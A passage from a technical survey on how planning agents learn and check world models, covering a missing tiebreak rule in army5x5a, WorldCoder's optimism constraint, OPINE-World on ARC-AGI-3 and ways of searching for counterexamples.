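For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. If one pair is completely wrong, δ is 1 and the limit falls to 1 + ε, or 2 steps. The formula, like the lemma, is nearly useless in this case, though it is useful when errors are small everywhere.

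### A missing rule in actual play

How much an omitted rule matters has to be measured by experiment. Aguilar Martín did this with the version of army5x5a that uses piece count to break ties at the 100-move limit. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of random games but, by the paper's estimate, about half of games between competent players, meaning agents that plan with tree search. The second figure is hard to reconcile with two other measurements in the paper, in which only 28% and 43% of competent games reached the move limit. By any of these figures, the rule comes into play far more often in competent games than in random ones.

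The main experiment used a hand-written model with all the exact rules of the game except the tiebreak. A planner with this model treats any game that reaches the limit as a draw, so its search assigns no value to being a piece ahead. This planner played against an agent that planned with the true rules. Both used Monte Carlo tree search with 600 simulations per move, and the true rules determined the result of each game.

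The agent that planned without the tiebreak rule scored 0.404 over 2,400 games, counting a draw as half a win. In a baseline of another 2,400 games, where both sides planned with the true rules, the score was 0.495. Missing the rule therefore lowered the agent's score by 0.091, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117 if each of the 20 random seeds counts as one observation. The reduction ranged from 0 to 0.19 across seeds.

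Leaving out the tiebreak rule would barely lower a model's score on a test of average accuracy. The positions where the tiebreak matters made up less than 1% of the states the planner visited, and models without the rule were right on at least 98% of those states.

Testing a hand-written model isolates the effect of one rule but leaves out the step where a language model writes the program. Aguilar Martín therefore repeated the experiment with programs written by a language model. Of the twenty written from the incomplete rules, nine had passed the acceptance test. All nine scored below the fair baseline, and together they scored 0.345 against its 0.499 on the same seeds, a difference of 0.154. The 20 control programs, written from the complete rules, all passed the test and scored only 0.024 below the baseline.

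The written programs lost 0.063 more than the hand-written model. Aguilar Martín suggests that they had other imperfections. The control group's loss of 0.024 is a rough estimate of the usual loss from such imperfections, which would account for less than half of the difference.

These results are consistent with the query bound but don't test it closely. In one measurement, 27.5% of competently played games reached the move limit. Because the search looks beyond the moves actually played, the probability that it queries the model at the move limit should be at least that high, well above the measured performance loss of 0.091.

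### Expected harm before the sample exists

A missing rule does harm through the acceptance test only if the sample fails to expose it. Aguilar Martín combines the two conditions in one formula:

expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N.

The second factor is the probability, derived earlier, that N random games all miss a rule of rarity r. The play cost is specific to one game, one planner and one kind of opponent. The query bound puts an upper limit on it, but its actual value must be measured by playing games.

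| Move limit | Rarity r | Expected harm, 20 games | Expected harm, 40 games | Expected harm, 80 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 140 | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

Aguilar Martín computed these values with a rounded play cost of 0.12. With the 0.091 from the largest experiment, they would all be about a quarter lower, and the middle entry would be 0.033.

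The entries are averages over samples, so 0.043 is not the expected harm of any single program. With a limit of 100 and 40 games, the test rejects the program for 64% of samples and accepts it for the other 36%, where it does its full harm in play. Doubling the sample to 80 games cuts the expected harm by about two thirds at a limit of 100, but only by about a quarter at 140.

The table assumes that the play cost stays the same when the move limit changes, but the evidence for this is indirect. At limits of 30, 60 and 100 moves, competent players reached the limit in 18%, 24% and 28% of games, while random players did so in 44%, 13% and 7%. The confidence intervals for the competent players overlap, but the estimates rise by more than half, so the assumption is only approximate.

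The assumption must fail for some rules. A rule that competent players never trigger has a play cost of 0, even though the formula on its own implies that the rarest rules do the most harm because a sample almost never catches them. A missed rule does harm only when the planner reaches situations that the sampling policy rarely reaches.

### Errors that change no decision

Some errors are harmless because they don't change the agent's plan, which neither the query bound nor the simulation lemma accounts for. Suppose the corridor had a lamp that changes colour at every step, and the model always predicted the wrong colour. Every predicted next state would be wrong, so the query bound would be 1 and ε_T would be 2, but the agent would take the same eight steps as before.

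Value equivalence, the criterion of Grimm and colleagues, covers this case. If the planner's value function v ignores the lamp, predicting the wrong colour for it leaves r + γv(s′) unchanged, and the updated value function ignores the lamp too. The same holds for every later update, so a planner that starts with such a function computes the same values as it would with the true model and chooses the same actions. The two models need to agree only for the value functions that the planner produces.

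Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, prove a similar result and test it in a small grid world, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six variables affect the task, including the agent's position and whether it has the key, and another six do not, such as the positions of two wandering objects. They added random noise to the predictions of an otherwise perfect model. The agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes when the noise was only on irrelevant variables, but in 37% when it was mostly on relevant ones, with nearly the same total error. Small errors in relevant variables can also be harmless. This planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, and the rounding removes noise of less than half a cell.

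Whether an error is harmless depends on the task. In the first task, one of the irrelevant variables was a colour that stayed fixed throughout an episode. In a second task, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard that ended the episode. A model with noise on that variable succeeded in 97% of episodes in the first task but only 82% in the second. The model was the same in both tasks, so an agent given a new goal can't assume that its model's errors are still harmless.

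Errors about unreachable states are certain to be harmless only if the model is right about every reachable state-action pair. An error about one reachable pair can lead the search into unreachable states, and the model's predictions about those states then affect the plan.

### How far the evidence goes

The play results for army5x5a come from one author and one purpose-built rule. Aguilar Martín acknowledges this and reports that such a rule was hard to find. Of six other invented rules, five for Connect Four and one for army5x5a, the four that strongly affected play decided between 12% and 75% of random games. One that decided 3% had only a weak effect, and one that decided none had no effect. In Connect Four, random players seem to reach by chance anything that a planner can force. The opponents were also ordinary tree-search agents, and a stronger one might exploit the missing rule more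 or win before the move limit.

Wang and colleagues provide independent support without designing a rule that the sample would miss. They trained a neural model on 12,000 random transitions, which rarely included picking up the key. Its total error was about the same as that of the noisy models with 97% success. But when the agent picked up the key, the model predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every route through the door therefore failed in the model, and the agent never reached the goal. With a model trained on the same number of transitions from a mixture of random and expert play, the agent succeeded in 70% of episodes.

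Their results also suggest that another average would be an unreliable replacement for total error. Among seven trained models, the one with the smallest error on relevant variables succeeded in only 4% of episodes. Its training loss excluded the irrelevant variables, and its rollouts drifted away from the training data.

Planning with a bad model can be worse than using no model. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, an agent that planned with a checked program as its world model scored 7.5, the same as with the true environment. A simple reactive rule with no model scored 5.0. When a language model predicted the next states instead, the agent scored 0.0. That score overstates the effect of wrong predictions, because that setup also treated unreadable replies as "nothing happens" and searched two steps ahead instead of three.

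For neural models in control tasks, average accuracy is sometimes a fair guide to planning performance. *ε-WM* (2026) compared eleven models with the same planner on a task where a robot's joints fail, and the more accurate models tended to earn higher returns (a rank correlation of 0.75). However, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that the two most accurate of three models did worse than random actions when pursuing distant goals in a navigation task. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), argues that the cause was the planner's objective, not prediction error. Poor results with an accurate model therefore do not prove that the model has a hidden error.

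## How does the counterexample loop refine a model?

When an agent acts on a wrong model, the environment may do something the model did not predict, and the agent can then replace the model. This approach comes from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method for writing programs automatically.

### Synthesis with a verifier

In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), a programmer writes a program with holes, called a sketch, and a separate specification, usually a slow but obviously correct version of the same function. A synthesizer then fills the holes so that the two agree on every input.

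*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) illustrates the loop with the problem of finding a constant C such that x × C equals x + x for every x. The search starts with one random input, say 0. Every constant works for 0, so the synthesizer might propose 5. A verifier then looks for an input where 5x differs from x + x, and returns 1. The next constant has to work for both 0 and 1, which leaves only 2. The verifier finds no failing input for 2, so the loop ends.

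Each failing input eliminates the candidate that failed on it, and all later candidates have to handle that input correctly. In practice, a few inputs tend to be enough. For one sketch of the AES cipher, the synthesizer found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after 600 candidates, from at least 2^32,768 possible settings. Solar-Lezama notes that some sketches would force the loop to go through every possible input, and that the guarantee only covers inputs up to a chosen size.

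*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that the verifier doesn't have to be able to prove a program correct. An automatic test generator can also supply counterexamples, but if the loop ends because the generator found none, the program may still be wrong.

### What is missing in an unknown environment

A verifier for world models would need the environment's true rules in a searchable form. But the agent has only the environment itself, where it can try one action in the current state and see the result.

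The environment is a much weaker source of counterexamples than the verifier in a sketching system. The verifier can examine any input, whereas the agent has to reach a state before it can check it. To find out what "use" does in cell 5 without the key, the corridor agent has to walk there. If it has already taken the key, it has to wait for a new episode, because nothing in the corridor makes it lose the key. The agent also never gets confirmation from the environment that its model is correct.

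The agent must decide which inputs to test using only the candidate model and the record of observations, because the environment, unlike a verifier, does not supply them.

### Replay failures and refutations

People who build these systems use "counterexample" for two events. In a replay failure, a newly written program mispredicts a transition already in the record. In a refutation, a new observation contradicts a model that had reproduced the whole record.

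A replay failure shows that a program is outside the version space. Repairing the program may bring it inside, but the version space stays the same because no new data have arrived. A refutation removes the current model from the version space, along with every other candidate that made the same wrong prediction. Once a model fits all the observed data, only a refutation can show that it is wrong.

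Correct predictions can also rule out models. Suppose the agent's current model is "the exit needs the key". If the agent tries the exit without the key and it stays shut, the result confirms that model and eliminates "the exit always opens". Tang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that only counterexamples shrink the set of possible models. But a correct prediction gives the agent no reason to change its current model, so any errors in that model remain.

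One refutation involved a gate in an ARC-AGI-3 game. According to the notes that *OPINE-World* reproduces, the program had a rule that pressing a plate moves the gate permanently. On levels 2 and 3 the agent had never pressed a plate twice without resetting the gate in between, so the record fitted both this rule and the rule that each press reverses the gate. Rewriting the program and replaying the record could not have shown which rule was right. Two presses on level 5 showed that it was the second.

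Lehrach and colleagues refined their programs only against stored play. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the written rules of a game, five recorded games of random play and up to 500 calls to write a program that passed every test made from those games. They then measured the finished programs on 10,000 transitions from 100 new games, in which some players moved at random and others used tree search, and again on the moves that came up in actual matches. For the five games with hidden information, the average accuracies were:

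| Game | Recorded games | New games | Matches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war | 100% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 90.4% | 500 |

The gin rummy programs never passed all their replay tests. The Hand of war programs passed every test after about 144 calls but still got almost 2% of new transitions wrong, and further calls could not help because no test was failing. Wrong predictions during matches of Hand of war and Leduc poker refuted the programs, but Lehrach and colleagues used them only to measure accuracy, not to make repairs. They say they learned each model in advance for efficiency, and they leave learning during play to future work. Aguilar Martín built on the same design, so the programs without the tiebreak rule stayed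 wrong however many games they lost.

### WorldCoder's loop

WorldCoder, the system that Tang and colleagues built, does learn from what happens when it acts. Its states are lists of objects with positions and other properties, and it receives each goal in words, such as "open the door". In outline, it works like this:

```
record, starts, model = [], [], None
for each episode:
    s, goal = first_state(), stated_goal()
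    starts.append((s, goal))
    until the episode ends:
        if len(record) >= 10 and not (phi1(model, record) and phi2(model, starts)):
            model = rewrite(model, record, starts)
        a = plan(model, s, goal)     # 5% of the time, a random action instead
        s2, r, done = act(a)
        record.append((s, a, r, s2, goal, done))
        s = s2
```

The agent begins with random actions, since it has no model to plan with until the record holds ten transitions. From then on, the model has to satisfy two constraints. The first, φ1, is data consistency. The second, φ2, is optimism: in the model, the agent must be able to reach the goal. For an episode that starts in state s₀, this means that there are actions a₁, …, a_ℓ and states s₁, …, s_ℓ such that

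T̂(s_{i−1}, a_i) = s_i for every i from 1 to ℓ, and R̂(s_{ℓ−1}, a_ℓ, s_ℓ) = (r, 1) with r > 0.

The 1 means the episode ends there. Checking φ1 means replaying the record, while checking φ2 means running a planner inside the model to look for such a route. A planner with a limited search depth can miss a long route, so the check can fail even when the model contains one.

When the model violates either constraint, a language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) rewrites the program. If the program gets some transitions wrong, the prompt includes them. One rewrite is often not enough, so the system keeps earlier versions and chooses which to revise next, preferring versions that have a high score and few revisions so far. The score is

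(transitions reproduced + starts with a route to the goal) / (all transitions + all starts),

except that the starts count only if the program reproduces every transition. Suppose the record has eight transitions and one start. A program that reproduces seven transitions scores 7/9, even if it has a route to the goal. One that reproduces all eight scores 8/9 without a route and 1 with one. So a version can't make up for a replay failure by being optimistic.

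Every mismatch in this rewriting step is a replay failure. Refutations come from the last few lines of the outline, where the agent acts and adds the result to the record. The agent checks the model and replans after every action, so it never continues with a plan from a model that an observation has just contradicted.

### Why the model has to be optimistic

Suppose the corridor agent has tried "use" in cells 3 and 4, where it has no effect. In the simplest program that fits this record, "use" never does anything and the reward is always 0. This program satisfies φ1, but every plan in it is worth 0, so the planner doesn't favor trying "use" anywhere else. If the planner breaks ties by choosing "left", the agent walks to cell 1 and keeps pushing against the wall, and every prediction is correct. This is self-confirming pessimism, in which an agent that follows a wrong model never collects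 the evidence against it.

Occasional random actions help only a little. If 5% of actions are random, the agent in cell 1 will try "use" about once every 60 steps, so it soon finds the key. But the repaired model may still predict a reward of 0 everywhere, and the planner then goes back to choosing "left". To leave, the agent would have to move right four times and try "use" again, all by chance, while the planner keeps choosing "left". This would take about 700 million actions on average. Breaking ties at random would be much faster, but then the agent would just be exploring at random.

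The constraint φ2 rules out the pessimistic model, which has no route to a reward. The language model must add a rule that makes the goal reachable, and the planner will then act on that rule, which may well be wrong. Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open a door with a key but has never found the key. A model that rewards touching the key would satisfy φ2. The real environment gives no such reward, but going to the key is still progress, and the attempt corrects the model.

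In a deterministic environment, an agent that follows such a route gets the predicted reward if every step turns out as predicted. Otherwise, the first step that turns out differently is a counterexample, which refutes a model that had fitted the record until then. Tang and colleagues use this to bound the number of actions the agent needs before it first reaches the goal.

They describe the model as correct when it succeeds, but success only requires correct predictions along the route. The corridor model in which "use" in cell 4 makes the agent drop the key would also succeed. Optimism doesn't reveal missed shortcuts either. Suppose "use" in cell 2 also ended the episode with a reward, and the model left this out. Once the model contained the longer route through cell 5, it would satisfy both constraints, and nothing would lead the planner to experiment in cell 2.

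### The corridor in three rounds

Suppose the corridor agent knows that it should leave through the exit in cell 5 and that there is a key in cell 1, but not how either works. To keep the example short, it starts with three exploratory actions instead of ten. It moves left, moves right back to cell 3, and learns that "use" does nothing there. It guesses correctly how movement works in the other cells, and its models differ only in their rules for the key and the exit.

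| Round | Rules for the key and the exit | Plan | Observation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Use" in cell 5 opens the exit | right twice, use | "Use" earns nothing and the episode continues | The exit needs the key |
| 2 | The exit needs the key, and stepping into cell 1 picks it up | left four times, right four times, use | After four steps the agent is in cell 1 without the key, so it abandons the other five actions | "Use" in cell 1 takes the key |
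| 3 | The exit needs the key, and "use" in cell 1 takes it | use, right four times, use | All six predictions are right and the agent gets the reward | None |

The models in rounds 1 and 2 fitted everything recorded before the agent acted on them, so the learner repaired each one only after a new observation contradicted it. A learner that refined only against stored play would have stopped once its program fitted the three exploratory actions, so it would have kept the first model and tried the locked exit forever.

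Optimism matters again after round 1. The simplest repair would be "the exit never opens", which fits all six transitions recorded by then. But it leaves no route to the goal, so it fails φ2, and the next guess must include a way out. The guess in round 2 is wrong about how to pick up the key, but this adds no steps because the agent had to go to cell 1 anyway. After the exploratory actions, the agent needs 13 steps, the same number as an agent that switches to the correct model immediately after finding the exit locked.

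When the loop ends, the agent has recorded 15 of the 30 state-action pairs. It never tested the other 15, but the final model gets them right because the agent's guesses about movement and "use" happened to be correct.

### What optimism changed in the experiments

WorldCoder (Tang et al., 2024) tested the same agent with and without φ2, so its experiments are still useful even though language models have become much better since GPT-4.

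In Minigrid, a set of small grid games, the agent had tasks such as unlocking doors and fetching objects. When it learned each game from scratch, it solved the harder ones only with the constraint φ2. In one published run, the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. Its first random actions only turned it, so GPT-4 wrote a program in which only turning had any effect. Under that program the agent could not reach the box, which violated φ2. GPT-4 then added a rule for moving forward, although it had never seen that action work, and the agent tried to walk through the locked door.

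The door stopped the agent, and the corrected program again had no route. GPT-4 then guessed how to pick things up, drop them and open doors, and assumed that the agent had to stand on an object to pick it up. The agent tried to step onto the key and couldn't. GPT-4 next guessed, correctly, that the agent could pick up an object in front of it. Two more corrections followed, one about how doors open and one about the agent being unable to pick up the box while holding the key. The agent then solved the task, after no more than 100 actions in total. Without φ2 it failed. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not use a world model, had still not learned the task after 300 million actions.

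The constraint also helped when the agent received a new goal in a familiar environment, since a model without a reward rule for that goal violates φ2. When Tang and colleagues instead simply asked GPT-4 for a new reward function, the agent struggled because nothing made GPT-4 correct its mistakes.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, φ2 made little difference, because the agent gets a reward for each box it places and random play soon earns some. In AlfWorld, a simulated household where a robot has to heat, cool and put away objects, the agent earned no reward on any task without φ2. With it, the agent usually succeeded in the first episode after about 20 exploratory steps. In later episodes it made small corrections to its model, such as learning that the robot can't take things out of a closed container. These results come from only three runs per task. The planner also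 used a partial reward for states and actions whose descriptions share words with the goal. This can't explain the difference, though, because the agent had the same partial reward when it failed without φ2.

### Experiments when no plan reaches a reward

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 sees a 64 × 64 grid of colors and isn't told the goal, the kinds of objects or what its actions do. It gets a reward only when it completes a level. An invented reward rule would therefore be a much less informed guess than in WorldCoder, where GPT-4 can use the goal's wording as a hint. WorldCoder cleared no level in the comparison that *OPINE-World* reports, but optimism may not be the reason, because WorldCoder was built for environments that supply a list of named objects.

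OPINE-World uses two language-model agents, both running Claude Opus 4.8. One plays the game, and the other writes the program, which must reproduce every recorded transition before a planner may use it. Until the playing agent has cleared a level, it runs experiments, and the system does not require a route to an imagined reward. The agent writes down hypotheses about the rules and the goal in ordinary language, then tries actions that would test them. To help it choose, a table of how each type of object has responded to each action shows which combinations have few or conflicting results.

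Once the player has cleared a level, the planner can use the program to search for a route to the next reward. The system compares each real step with the prediction and abandons the plan at the first mismatch, since later steps may depend on the same wrong rule. Stopping early also saves actions, which count against the score. Before rewriting the program, the system may collect up to three errors or make up to five more moves, so that one rewrite can address several errors.

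In every third round of rewriting, another language-model agent, the critic, reads a program that has passed the replay test. It looks for weaknesses that replay can't detect, such as positions that fit only one level or interactions that the program leaves out. The critic's objections are opinions about the program, not observations of the game. The agent rewriting the program fixes what it can and replays the record again. Objections that need new evidence become suggestions for experiments.

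A game with three cups shows how an experiment can test the goal separately from the transition model. The playing agent thought it had to fill all the cups, and it found a sequence of moves that should do so. All three cups filled at once, as the transition model predicted, but the reward was 0. The agent still had plenty of moves left, so it ruled out a shortage of moves as the reason and dropped its hypothesis about the goal. The system later completed the game in 369 actions, compared with 518 for the human reference.

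The full system completed 20 of the 25 public games and 160 of 183 levels, and scored 78.4 out of 100 for efficient play. Without the table and the uncertainty estimates that guide its experiments, it completed 12 games and 126 levels and scored 58.2. Each version played each game only once, so luck may have affected individual results, but the smaller version never cleared a level that the full system missed. In a separate comparison limited to 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0 and the version without the table scored 53.0. A third version, which also had no table but replaced 10% of its planned action sequences with random exploration of an object, scored 39.5, so random exploration did not make up for the lack of directed experiments.

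None of these comparisons measures how much the counterexample loop contributes, because every version kept it. The developers did not try removing it, since they expected the system to become unstable without one of its parts. Another coding agent, baseline1, which also checks its program against past transitions and plans with it, scored 63.7 and completed 14 games. It ran on a different language model, GPT-5.5, so the difference of about 15 points may not be due to design alone.

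Written notes also reduced the number of actions the agent needed. The notes list the rules the agent has rejected and why, including the gate's change from a permanent move to a reversal. In five runs each on the first three levels of one game, the full system averaged 217 actions, while a version that kept no explanations between rewrites averaged 438.

Even so, the resulting programs were far from correct. In a test on the same game, the program-writing agent received a fixed record of 757 actions, and the experimenters then checked its programs on 100,000 transitions from random play. The acceptance test requires a program to replay the record perfectly, but the full system's programs predicted only 83.9% of the new transitions exactly, on average over five runs. Without the table, the average was 71.6%, and without the notes it was 66.9%.

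Finding many counterexamples doesn't guarantee progress, either. In a game about docking shapes together, the version without the table tried one arrangement after another and got a reward of 0 each time. Each failure refuted an idea about the goal, but every arrangement combined moves the agent already knew. Hundreds of actions later, it was still docking the same shapes and hadn't found the interaction the level required.

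## How can an agent look for counterexamples on purpose?

An agent that plans for reward tests its model along the routes it takes. To find errors elsewhere, such as a missed shortcut, it has to choose some actions for what they can reveal about the model.

The methods differ in what they require and in what we can conclude when they find no counterexample. The table compares them on one error, the corridor model's prediction that the exit always opens.

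| Method | What it needs | Cost of finding the error | What it shows if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | New episodes | 27 three-action episodes on average | Errors are probably rare in random play |
| Disagreement between models | At least two models that fit the data | 3 actions | The models agree with each other wherever the search looked |
| Following a trusted player | A good player of the real game | Never finds it | That player's games met no error |
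| Adversarial search | The real game in a searchable form | 5 states examined | The examined states contain no error |
| Exhaustive testing | Resets and a limit on the number of states | At most 92 actions | The model is correct, if the limit holds |

The simplest method is random play, which takes an average of 1/r episodes to trigger a rule of rarity r, or about 40 games for the tiebreak in army5x5a.

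### Experiments on which models disagree

Suppose the agent keeps two models that fit its past observations, "the exit needs the key" and "the exit always opens". In cell 3, both models predict the same result for every action, so no single action there can distinguish them. The agent has to search for a sequence of actions for which the models predict different results.

Breadth-first search can find a sequence of actions on which the two models disagree by running them side by side. Both start in the same state and the search stops at the first difference, so it has to follow only one state at a time and makes at most 30 comparisons. It finds the sequence "right, right, use". For the last action, one model predicts a reward of 1 and the end of the episode, while the other predicts that nothing happens. The agent then carries out the three actions, and the result must refute at least one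 of the models. An agent that planned only for reward with the correct model would take the eight-step route and never rule out the other model.

If this search covers every reachable state and finds no difference, no experiment can distinguish the two models, but both may still be wrong. For example, if "use" in cell 2 were a shortcut to the reward, neither model would predict it, so the search would never lead the agent to try it.

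With more than two candidates, the agent can look for the experiment that divides them best. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system that picks the intervention for which its hypotheses' predictions differ most. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) starts from the expected information gain, which also accounts for each model's probability. If the candidates are equally probable and each predicts one definite result, the gain is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of candidates that predict result i. With eight candidates, an experiment that splits them four against four gives 1 bit, while a seven-to-one split gives 0.54 bits on average.

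Listing every candidate model soon becomes impractical. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) calculate that two actions and five yes-or-no facts allow 7¹⁰ models, about 280 million. Their system works out what a robot or other agent can do by considering one detail at a time, such as whether an action requires a certain fact to be true, requires it to be false or doesn't depend on it. A planner finds a sequence of actions for which two partial models that differ on that detail predict different results, and the system asks the agent what the result would be. The answer eliminates at least one of the partial models and every complete model that contains it. But each question specifies a starting state, so the method needs a simulator that can start from any state.

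An agent in a real environment has to reach the starting state on its own. Zeng and colleagues' system can give its planner a goal other than winning, such as reaching a situation where the agent can test a rule it is unsure about. The planner then uses the current program to search for a way there.

### How much does choosing the experiments help?

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* includes a direct comparison. Most of its authors work for Quome, the company behind the software being tested. The environment simulates a software team that can ship features, fix bugs or clean up old code. Shipping adds "debt", then adds a number of bugs equal to the debt divided by a number k, rounded down. The experimenters listed 108 possible rules, which differed in k and in the sizes of three other effects. They chose one as the hidden true rule and removed any candidate that an observation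 contradicted.

A passive agent acted at random, while an active agent chose the action that best split the remaining candidate rules. Over five hidden rules, the active agent needed an average of 11.2 transitions to identify the rule, and the passive agent needed 14.7. The passive agent failed to identify two of the five rules within its budget, so 14.7 understates how long passive learning takes, whether those two were left out of the average or counted as finished when the budget ran out.

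The two unresolved rules had high values of k. A rule with a divisor k of 4 and one with a divisor of 5, for example, predict the same number of bugs until the debt reaches 4, and random actions rarely let the debt build up that far. The active agent built up enough debt because it broke ties in favour of shipping. The experimenters added that preference to make k observable, so the paper exaggerates when it describes this agent as knowing nothing about the rule. Without this hint, an agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to accumulate debt. It would have to plan a sequence of actions, as in the corridor.

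The experiment was also easy in one respect, because the true rule was always on the list. In an earlier test in the same paper, three language models had to write the rules from random transitions alone, and their programs averaged between 33% and 43% on the test cases. The paper attributes these low scores to uninformative data. But even the best-fitting programs reproduced only about 90% of that data, so the models also failed to fit the transitions they were given.

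### When all the candidates share an error

*World-Time Compute* reports a test in which comparing the answers of 30 programs with the majority's answers caught every error and raised no false alarms. It also notes that this method fails if most of the programs misread a rule in the same way, and programs written by the same language model from the same instructions are likely to share mistakes. For army5x5a, comparing the programs that had passed their acceptance test would not have revealed the missing tiebreak, because it was in neither their instructions nor their samples.

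Murphy's system uses a language model to propose new candidate models when its best model predicts a new result badly or fits the existing data poorly. This helps once an experiment has exposed the error its models share, but the system still chooses experiments based on disagreements among the models it already has.

For neural world models, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, describe a similar weakness. A model's uncertainty about its own predictions, or the disagreement among several models, is most reliable where data are plentiful and least reliable where they are scarce. Their method brings in a second source of information, videos that show what happened but not which actions caused it. It works in four steps:

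1. A generator trained on the videos proposes several states that might plausibly come next.
2. An inverse model, which infers the action that leads from one state to another, names an action for each.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action.
4. The agent carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state, and both models learn from the outcome.

Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 5 with the key, its world model predicts that the exit never opens, and a video shows an episode ending there. The generator produces that ending, and the inverse model infers that the action was "use". The world model predicts that "use" does nothing, which conflicts with the generated ending, so the agent tries the exit.

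The method relies on actions being easier to infer than complete outcomes. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear world, where the world model's expected error is larger than the inverse model's by a factor of at least

(d_s + d_a)/(2d_z) · d_s/d_a · (σ_s/(λσ_a))²,

and by more when data are scarce. Here d_s and d_a are the numbers of values that describe the state and the action, and d_z is the number of state values needed to recognise the action. σ_s measures the noise in the environment, σ_a the remaining ambiguity about the action, and λ how strongly a mistaken action changes the predicted state. With 100 state values, 2 action values, 4 relevant state values, equal noise and λ = 1, the factor is about 640.

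A mismatch is only a reason to run an experiment, because the proposed state may be impossible or the inferred action may be wrong. Finding no mismatch also shows little if the generator never proposed a state where the model is wrong.

Liu and colleagues report that, across nine simulated tasks, their method needed about half as much data as the alternatives and improved the resulting policies by more than 22%. In a small grid world, the method reduced prediction error about as well as a selector that had access to the world model's true errors. But the methods in these experiments chose from trajectories that other policies had already produced, so the results don't show whether an agent could have reached the informative states itself.

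### Following a good player

An agent can also test its model where a competent player would use it. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how much this can matter. Two players each receive a secret type, 0 or 1, then alternate turns until each has taken eight. On each turn, the player chooses between two actions, one safe and one that loses immediately. Which action is safe depends on the player's own type and how many turns that player has taken. At the end, each player guesses the other's type. If only one player is right, that player wins. Otherwise, the game is a draw.

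A program that plays Beacon needs a belief function, which works out the opponent's possible types from the moves so far. Inferring the type is easy because a single safe move reveals it. Aguilar Martín wrote a belief function by hand that is correct until the final round and then returns the wrong type.

Two random players both survive to the final round with probability (1/2)^16, or once in 65,536 games. In 2,000 random games, 8,156 checks of the function found no mismatch. An agent that used the function then lost all 1,200 of its games against a correct player, whereas two correct players always draw.

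Replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that used the true rules exposed the error, with 4 mismatches in 8,190 checks. If the planner had used the faulty model instead, the model's errors could have led it to avoid the situations that reveal them.

One game was enough because every competent game of Beacon reaches the final round. Most errors would take more games to expose. If the tiebreak in army5x5a decided a quarter of competent games, for example, ten competent games would expose the error with probability 0.94, compared with 0.23 for ten random games. In the corridor, a trusted player's games would never expose the model in which the exit always opens, because the player always takes the key before trying the exit.

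Aguilar Martín also tried an adversarial search, which doesn't need a player. It explores the true game, always continuing from the deepest unfinished position, and compares the belief function with the truth at each position. It found the error after 17 positions and 34 checks. Beacon is an unusually easy case because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one line of play to follow. In most games the number of positions multiplies with every move, and a search that stops early can't rule out errors in the positions it left out.

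All three checks compare the belief function with the truth about the hidden types, so they require access to the true game. An agent in an unknown environment has neither a trusted planner nor a searchable copy of the rules, but it can play using its own model and compare the results with the model's predictions. This would work in Beacon because the safe moves depend only on the player's own type, so the agent would reach the final round, guess wrongly and lose, contrary to its model's prediction. Playing this way would not expose a self-confirming model such as "the exit never opens".

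### Proving what the model implies

An agent can also derive claims from its model and try to refute them. In the corridor, "the exit needs the key" implies that leaving takes at least eight actions. The proof can rest on three claims: an action moves the agent by at most one cell, only "use" in cell 1 gives it the key, and only "use" in cell 5 with the key ends the episode. Any shorter way out would refute at least one of them. The agent therefore has a reason to try "use" in cell 2, where the undiscovered shortcut might be, even though its best plan never includes this.

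In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns a game's rules by playing and then writes such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They tested it on two levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game that they had made impossible to win. Winning required at least 19 units on one level and 36 on the other, but the budgets were one unit short, at 18 and 35. The system had to work out whether each level could be won.

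To prove a minimum cost for winning a level, the agent assigns a number V to every state. If V at each state is at most the cost of any action plus V at the state that action leads to, and V is at most 0 wherever the level is won, then any sequence of actions that wins the level costs at least V at the starting state. This holds even for sequences the agent has never tried.

In all six runs, the system produced a valid proof that the level was impossible under its learned rules. In four, the minimum cost it proved was also correct for the real game. In the other two, the minimums it proved, 20 and 47, were too high because its rules left out moves that allowed a lower-cost win.

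The experimenters then told the system only that a more efficient win existed. It went back to the game and found both mistakes. It had missed that the player could collect fuel by growing onto it, and it had thought a shot was out of range when terrain had blocked it. All six bounds were then correct, allowing for a convention about how to count the final move. But an agent on its own would not have received this hint, which came from an exhaustive search of the real game.

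In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues tested whether the proofs help to locate errors. They put one false rule into a model of the first level and asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find a move in the real game that contradicted it. Claude had the faulty model, its proof and access to the game, and it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. It succeeded in 29 when given a list of the rules that the proof used, and in 30 when told which rule was false. The list therefore helped almost as much as knowing the false rule. In the 12 runs that failed even with that knowledge, the remaining difficulty was finding or creating a situation where the rule made a wrong prediction.

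### Testing everything

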